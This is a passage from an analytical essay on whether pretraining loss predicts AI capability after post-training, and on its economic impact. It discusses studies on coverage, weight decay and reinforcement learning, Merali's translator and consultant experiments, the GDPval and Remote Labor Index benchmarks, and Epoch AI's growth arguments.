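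Chen and colleagues designed this task to make loss and coverage diverge, and they used a tiny model with six layers. The experiment shows that the two can diverge, but not how often they do in large language models. Chen and colleagues cite separate 2025 work by Feng Chen, Raventós and others, which found that the success rate over $N$ attempts can fall as training continues and loss improves. A similar situation is plausible in research. Unusual approaches are rare in the training text, and a model can lower its average loss by dropping them in favor of the usual ones if it can't predict when they apply.

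Coverage can't directly replace loss in forecasts because, like the KL divergence, it depends on the true probability of human text, which nobody knows. Chen and colleagues propose a method for choosing among a few models without knowing that probability. They compare each model with every other and count the test answers to which the other model gives at least $N$ times as much probability. They then choose the model whose highest count is lowest. In the graph experiment, this method picked better versions of the model than choosing by lowest loss did. But it only compares existing models, and forecasting requires a curve that extends to models nobody has built.

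### Predicting results after post-training

Chen and colleagues list several studies in which models that were better at predicting the next token weren't better after further training. Zeng and others (2025) found that a model's loss after pretraining is not a dependable guide to how well it will do after fine-tuning. Springer and others (2025) found that pretraining a model on an unusually large amount of text for its size, which lowers its loss, can make it harder to fine-tune. This fits poorly with scaling laws, in which more tokens always help.

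The weight-decay experiments by Han and colleagues allow a direct comparison between choosing a base model by its loss and by its results after fine-tuning. The table covers five groups of models that use the Llama 2 and OLMo 2 designs. For each group, it gives the weight decay with the lowest pretraining loss and the one with the best average results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

| Models | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest loss | Weight decay with the best results |
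|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 design, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 design, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2 design, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the model with the lowest loss wasn't the best one to fine-tune. The exception was the largest model, so the mismatch between loss and fine-tuned performance might shrink with scale, but one case can't establish that. The finding also applies only to models whose loss was still reasonable. Very strong weight decay ruined the loss, so a developer who ignored loss altogether would do worse than one who relied on it too much.

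Han and colleagues trained their models on worked solutions, not with reinforcement learning. One of their measures was whether any of 16 attempts was correct, which is close to best-of-N, but they measured this after fine-tuning. Forecasters most need an experiment that applies the same reinforcement learning to base models with a wide range of losses, then checks whether the models with lower loss still perform better.

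### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If post-training only brings out what a base model can already do, pretraining sets the limit on capability, and its loss is worth considering in forecasts. But a forecast from loss alone would not account for any abilities that post-training adds.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, argues that a model acquires most of its capabilities in pretraining and that RLHF merely elicits them. Its evidence is that RLHF needs little feedback to change a model's behavior in new situations. The inference is reasonable for politeness or following instructions but weaker for reasoning, where developers now use much more reinforcement learning and reward answers that a program can check.

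Yue and others (2025) made a stronger case with models trained in that way. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but as both got more attempts, the base models caught up and then solved more. One would expect this if training had moved probability toward solutions the base model already had and dropped some rarer ones. Wu and others (2025) reached a similar view and called the base model an "invisible leash". Chen and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that best-of-N results indicate how a model will do after reinforcement learning. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that base models' internal states predicted RLHF models' future tokens better than RLHF models' states predicted those of base models, as if RLHF models wrote a narrower selection of what base models write.

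One good reason not to treat the base model's coverage as a ceiling, however, is that a correct final answer needn't come from correct reasoning. If the answer to a math problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 63% chance of hitting it at least once in 1,000 attempts. A base model's success over many attempts can therefore include a lot of luck. Chen and colleagues distinguish coverage of final answers from coverage of whole solutions because a model can have good coverage of answers but poor coverage of the reasoning that justifies them.

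Training can also build long solutions out of short ones. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and the base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It writes the complete proof about once in ten billion attempts, so best-of-N sampling won't find it in practice, and reinforcement learning on this proof alone has almost no successes to reward. But a developer can first train the model on proofs of one or two steps, where rewards are common. If that raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will complete the ten-step proof about 35% of the time.

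People who say that reinforcement learning elicits abilities and people who say that it adds them could both accept this example, with one side looking at the individual steps and the other at the whole proof. The whole proof matters more for a forecast, and its probability rose by a factor of more than three billion with no change in pretraining loss. Experiments would have to show whether real training generalizes this well from short problems to long ones, and Chen and colleagues say that the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to work are unclear.

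Both best-of-N and this kind of training also need a way to check answers. Suppose a model produces a correct research idea once in 10,000 attempts, and a reviewer accepts every correct idea but also one in every 1,000 wrong ones. Only about 9% of the accepted ideas are correct. Good coverage is therefore much less useful in fields where telling a good answer from a bad one is almost as hard as finding a good one.

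### GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models

OpenAI's models from 2024 and 2025 are the best-known example of capability improving by means other than larger pretraining runs. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first of its o-series, after training it with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. In February 2025, it released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far and a step forward in scaling up pretraining. GPT-4.5 did much worse on competition mathematics than o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. GPT-5, released in August 2025, can also reason before it answers. Epoch AI estimated that its training took less compute than GPT-4.5's, including reinforcement learning.

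OpenAI hasn't published pretraining losses for any of these models, so outsiders can only infer them. By the Chinchilla scaling law, ten times as much compute lowers the reducible loss by about a third, so GPT-4.5's base model may well have had the lowest loss of the group. But better training text or a better design could have given GPT-5's base model an equally low loss with less compute.

On the most natural reading, a model can gain a lot of ability in mathematics and programming without a lower pretraining loss. This counts against any forecast that treats a particular loss as necessary. It also helps explain why METR's time horizons grew far faster than the reducible loss could account for.

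Comparing GPT-4.5 with o3-mini gives weaker evidence about whether a lower loss helps when everything else is equal, because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without the kind of training that makes the o-series reason at length. The comparison mostly shows what that training adds. Measuring the value of GPT-4.5's extra pretraining would require giving its base model and a smaller one the same reinforcement learning and comparing the results.

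### The case for keeping the proxy

A defender of the proxy can accept nearly all of this. Developers still start with a base model, and Chen and colleagues say that more pretraining compute and data often let post-training produce a stronger model. Their theory gives a reason to expect this, because the share of human answers that the model misses goes to zero at every $N$ as the divergence goes to zero. The cases in which lower loss goes with worse results involve fairly small differences in loss, special training settings or tasks that researchers designed for the purpose. None shows that a base model with a much higher loss would make a better starting point.

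This defense works for the weak claim that lower loss tends to go with more capability, if the models compared had similar post-training. A forecaster who plots capability against loss for models from different years will mix the effects of better pretraining and better post-training. The resulting curve will look steeper than the one for pretraining alone, and it will stop holding when post-training improves faster or slower than before.

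The Direct Approach's soft upper bound on the compute needed to build a machine researcher still holds if post-training makes it possible with less. Post-training raises the loss, but that doesn't undermine the bound, because a developer can keep the base model and use whichever version works better. Li and colleagues suggest combining the two, using the base model to predict what will happen and the post-trained model to decide what to do.

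But a bound can be true and still be too high to be of much use to forecasters. On the refitted Chinchilla constants, reaching a reducible loss of 0.0055 nats takes about $8 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. If good post-training could turn a base model with a reducible loss of 0.05 nats into a capable researcher, pretraining that model would take about $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, less by a factor of more than 200,000. The 0.05 figure is made up, and forecasters can't work out the right one from pretraining loss, because it depends on how well developers can train and check models after pretraining. Epoch AI judges that the bound is at most a few orders of magnitude too high, but that estimate would have to include the gap from post-training too.

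## How far loss or training compute predicts economic results

A forecast of economic effects from benchmark scores also has to estimate whether the model can do real jobs and whether people will use it widely enough to change economic output. A model could score perfectly on translation benchmarks and still save translators no time if they felt they had to check every sentence.

Loss is hard to connect with either step. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) calls it an open question how lower loss translates into productivity. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two randomized experiments on a closely related question. The experiments relate people's work to the training compute of the model they used, which stands in for its loss.

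### Merali's two experiments

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier paper with the same main title, reports the first experiment. Merali recruited 300 professional translators who work from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one short text unaided, then five more either unaided or with one of 13 language models. Three experienced translators graded the results out of 7, and high grades earned a bonus. Translators without a model took ten minutes per text on average, and those with one took about seven.

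The second experiment had over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, who again used either one of 13 models or no model. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. In one, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's report on whether a textile company should expand to Greece. Participants earned \$15 for acceptable work, or \$30 if it was graded at least 5 out of 7.

The table shows how results changed with a tenfold increase in the model's training compute.

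| Outcome | Translators | Consultants, data analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | −12.3% | about −6% (not significant) |
| Grade of a person's work with the model | +0.25 | −0.03 on analytical tasks (not significant) |
| Total pay per minute | +16.1% | +\$0.22 (not significant) |
| Grade of the model's work alone | not reported | +0.51 on analytical tasks |

The translators clearly did better with models that had used more compute. Most of the time savings went to slower translators, who needed 21.1% less time per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 4.9% for faster ones. But the models' compute spanned only a little over two orders of magnitude. Models with more compute also tend to be newer and better post-trained, so some of the gains attributed to compute may come from other improvements. The 12.3% estimate also depends somewhat on the statistical method, since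 Merali's regression on the logarithm of time gives about 9%.

The second experiment doesn't establish that compute helped, because its margin of error for time runs from a saving of about 16% to an increase of about 6%. Merali did find a significant 8% reduction in time for each year later that a model was released, and attributes 56% of it to compute and the rest to better algorithms. That split isn't reliable because the two regressions cover different people. The regression on release dates includes people who had no model and treats them as if they had one from November 2022, so part of the 8% is the benefit of having any model. The regression on compute leaves those people out, so it's hard to subtract one result from the other.

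The most surprising result is that much more capable models did not measurably improve people's finished work on analytical tasks, even though a better grade would have doubled many participants' pay. The best models earned grades above 6 working alone, but people who used them averaged only about 4.35. People who used the weakest models got about the same grade, although those models scored only 3.3 to 3.7 alone. Merali concludes that people improve weak drafts and make strong ones worse. Another possible explanation is that many participants asked for help with only part of the task and never saw a draft as good as the one the model could have written.

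### What ten times the compute means for loss

The Chinchilla scaling law implies that ten times the compute lowers reducible loss by 30% with the original constants, or 34% with the refitted ones. A 30% lower reducible loss therefore corresponded to about 12% less time per text for translators.

This conversion assumes that all the models used the same kind of training text, tokenizer and architecture, and that developers split their compute optimally between parameters and tokens. It also ignores post-training. These assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly for 13 commercial and open models, so the conversion is only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

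Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the reducible loss. The Direct Approach's worked example requires a reducible loss 45 times lower than Chinchilla's, which takes between ten and eleven tenfold increases in compute. If each tenfold increase kept cutting translators' time by 12.3%, translators using a model at that loss would still need about a quarter as long per text as they did with a model at Chinchilla's level. Consultants would need about half as long if each tenfold increase cut their time by 6%, though that figure is uncertain.

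Those savings are valuable but not comparable to the industrial revolution. The trend would probably break before then, because once a model can do the whole job, people no longer have to spend time on it. An experiment on people who work with a model can't show at what loss that would happen.

### Tests on paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do paid work alone. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. An expert needs about seven hours for each task. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared unlabeled work from models and people. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work rated at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

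*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 240 whole projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. On average, a project took a person 28.9 hours and cost \$633. Three evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best system, an agent called Manus, met that standard on six projects (2.5%).

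Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts Fable 5 at 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. These scores predate newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares both tests with APEX-Agents, a third test from the company Mercor. The scores in the table are from February 2026.

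| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Who grades the work | Experts, against a person's work | A language model, with a checklist | People, against a freelancer's work |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

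The gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index could partly exist because a project fails if any important part of it fails. If a project had ten independent parts and a model got each one right 74% of the time, it would get all ten right in only about 5% of projects. Longer projects presumably have more parts, so they should fail more often, but the Center for AI Safety found that they don't. A time horizon therefore describes this kind of work poorly, and the type of work seems to matter more than its length. Models did well at separating vocals from music or coding an interactive chart, and badly at jobs like transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

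### Why similar models can get different scores

Paid work depends on skills that loss on text barely measures, if at all. In GDPval, GPT-5 was best at following instructions and calculating correctly, while Claude Opus 4.1 was best at making documents and slides look good. A forecaster couldn't have predicted from the two models' losses on web text which would make better-looking slides.

Scores also depend on the instructions and software around a model. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check its work carefully and view its files as images before submitting them. The share of comparisons it won rose by five percentage points, although its parameters, and therefore its loss, had not changed.

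The rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 15.8% is hard to interpret because the test setup changed along with the models. For the newer models, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project, installed over 30 professional applications, and had a second agent criticize the work so that the first could revise it. Better models probably account for much of the rise, but nobody has measured how much.

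Models with the same score can take very different numbers of turns, or rounds of acting and seeing the result, to do a task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its index of coding agents, but on GDPval tasks Astra averaged 24 turns and Fable 5.1 averaged 60. Such differences can affect cost and speed, and so whether a business finds a model worth using.

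Convincing output can hide poor work, as it did in one Remote Labor Index project. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been based on was crude and malformed. Someone who saw only the picture might have accepted the work. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects acceptable, nearly three times the share that human evaluators accepted, partly because it couldn't reliably open and inspect 3D files. The same problem could arise if a judge reads a model's research paper without checking the data.

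High scores on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index wouldn't mean that models could replace whole professions. GDPval's prompts contain everything the model needs to know about the task, while people at work often have to find out what the task is. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham expect a model with near-perfect scores to change office work much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more time on planning and checking.

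### From savings on tasks to economic growth

Merali uses the second experiment to estimate that AI could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. The estimate is the product of the share of work that AI can affect (19.9%), labor's share of costs (57%) and the productivity gain on the affected tasks (175%).

The last number is probably much too high. It starts from the finding that people with a model earned 81% more base pay per minute, and adds five years of 8% time savings. But the average time per task fell by only about 10%, which wasn't statistically significant. Average pay per minute can rise a lot even when average time doesn't fall. If two people each finish a \$15 task in 20 minutes, they earn \$0.75 a minute. If one takes 5 minutes and the other 35, the average time is still 20 minutes, but average pay per minute is \$1.71.

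The economist Daron Acemoglu's method also requires the percentage saved on costs, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 64% less time per task. Using 64% instead of 175% lowers the estimate from 20% to about 7%.

Even 20% over a decade is less than 2% a year, which is far from transformative. But the calculation assumes that the economy keeps doing the same tasks and that AI doesn't speed up technological progress. It therefore excludes the effect that the last premise of the Direct Approach relies on, that AI able to do research would greatly accelerate research.

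### Whether the ability to do research would be transformative

Barnett has conceded that he assumed this premise without defending it, because he considered it separate from forecasting when models will reason reliably over long sequences. He suggested combining his method with a model of what happens after they do.

Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* gives an argument that could support the premise. Doubling an economy's workers, tools and buildings should roughly double its output, and the extra workers' ideas should raise it further because everyone can use an idea at once. Human populations grow slowly, but companies can copy software as fast as they can build computers to run it. If AI can replace human workers, the number of workers and the rate of new ideas could both grow very quickly.

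Epoch AI finds that growth could be explosive even without new ideas. It assumes the brain does about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, software could be as useful per FLOP as the brain, and a dollar buys $4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. A digital worker would then cost about \$9 an hour. If society spent about 45% of its output on more computers, the economy would grow by over 30% a year.

The model in the Direct Approach's worked example wouldn't be expensive to use by this measure. It has about $2 \times 10^{15}$ parameters, and writing a token takes roughly two FLOP per parameter, so at the same price a 5,600-token paper would cost about \$56. Training the model would be enormously expensive, but once someone has paid for that, the price of writing papers is unlikely to hold back research.

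The time needed for experiments might limit how much a better model speeds up research. Suppose a laboratory spends half its time on experiments and the other half on thinking and writing. If a model did all the thinking and writing instantly, the laboratory would produce only twice as many findings. A good model could increase output further by choosing more informative experiments, and some fields, such as mathematics, need hardly any experiments. The gain could therefore be much more than double in some fields and less in others, and neither loss nor the length of a paper predicts how large it would be overall.

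Epoch AI's argument also starts from an AI that can automate most important tasks in the economy, whereas the Direct Approach's threshold concerns research papers. To get from research papers to that level of automation, AI researchers would have to invent machines and software to do the remaining work, and companies would have to build and adopt them. That could well happen, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity, airplanes and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. The consultants, data analysts and managers in Merali's second experiment already had access to the models, but their grades were no higher with models trained with more compute.

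AI could also transform the economy without first being able to do research. Epoch AI notes that people could do nearly 40% of US jobs entirely remotely, and argues that automating purely intellectual work would plausibly raise economic growth many times over. Most of those jobs don't involve writing scientific papers. If models learned to do those jobs before they could do research, a forecast based on the loss needed for research would give too late a date for the transformation.
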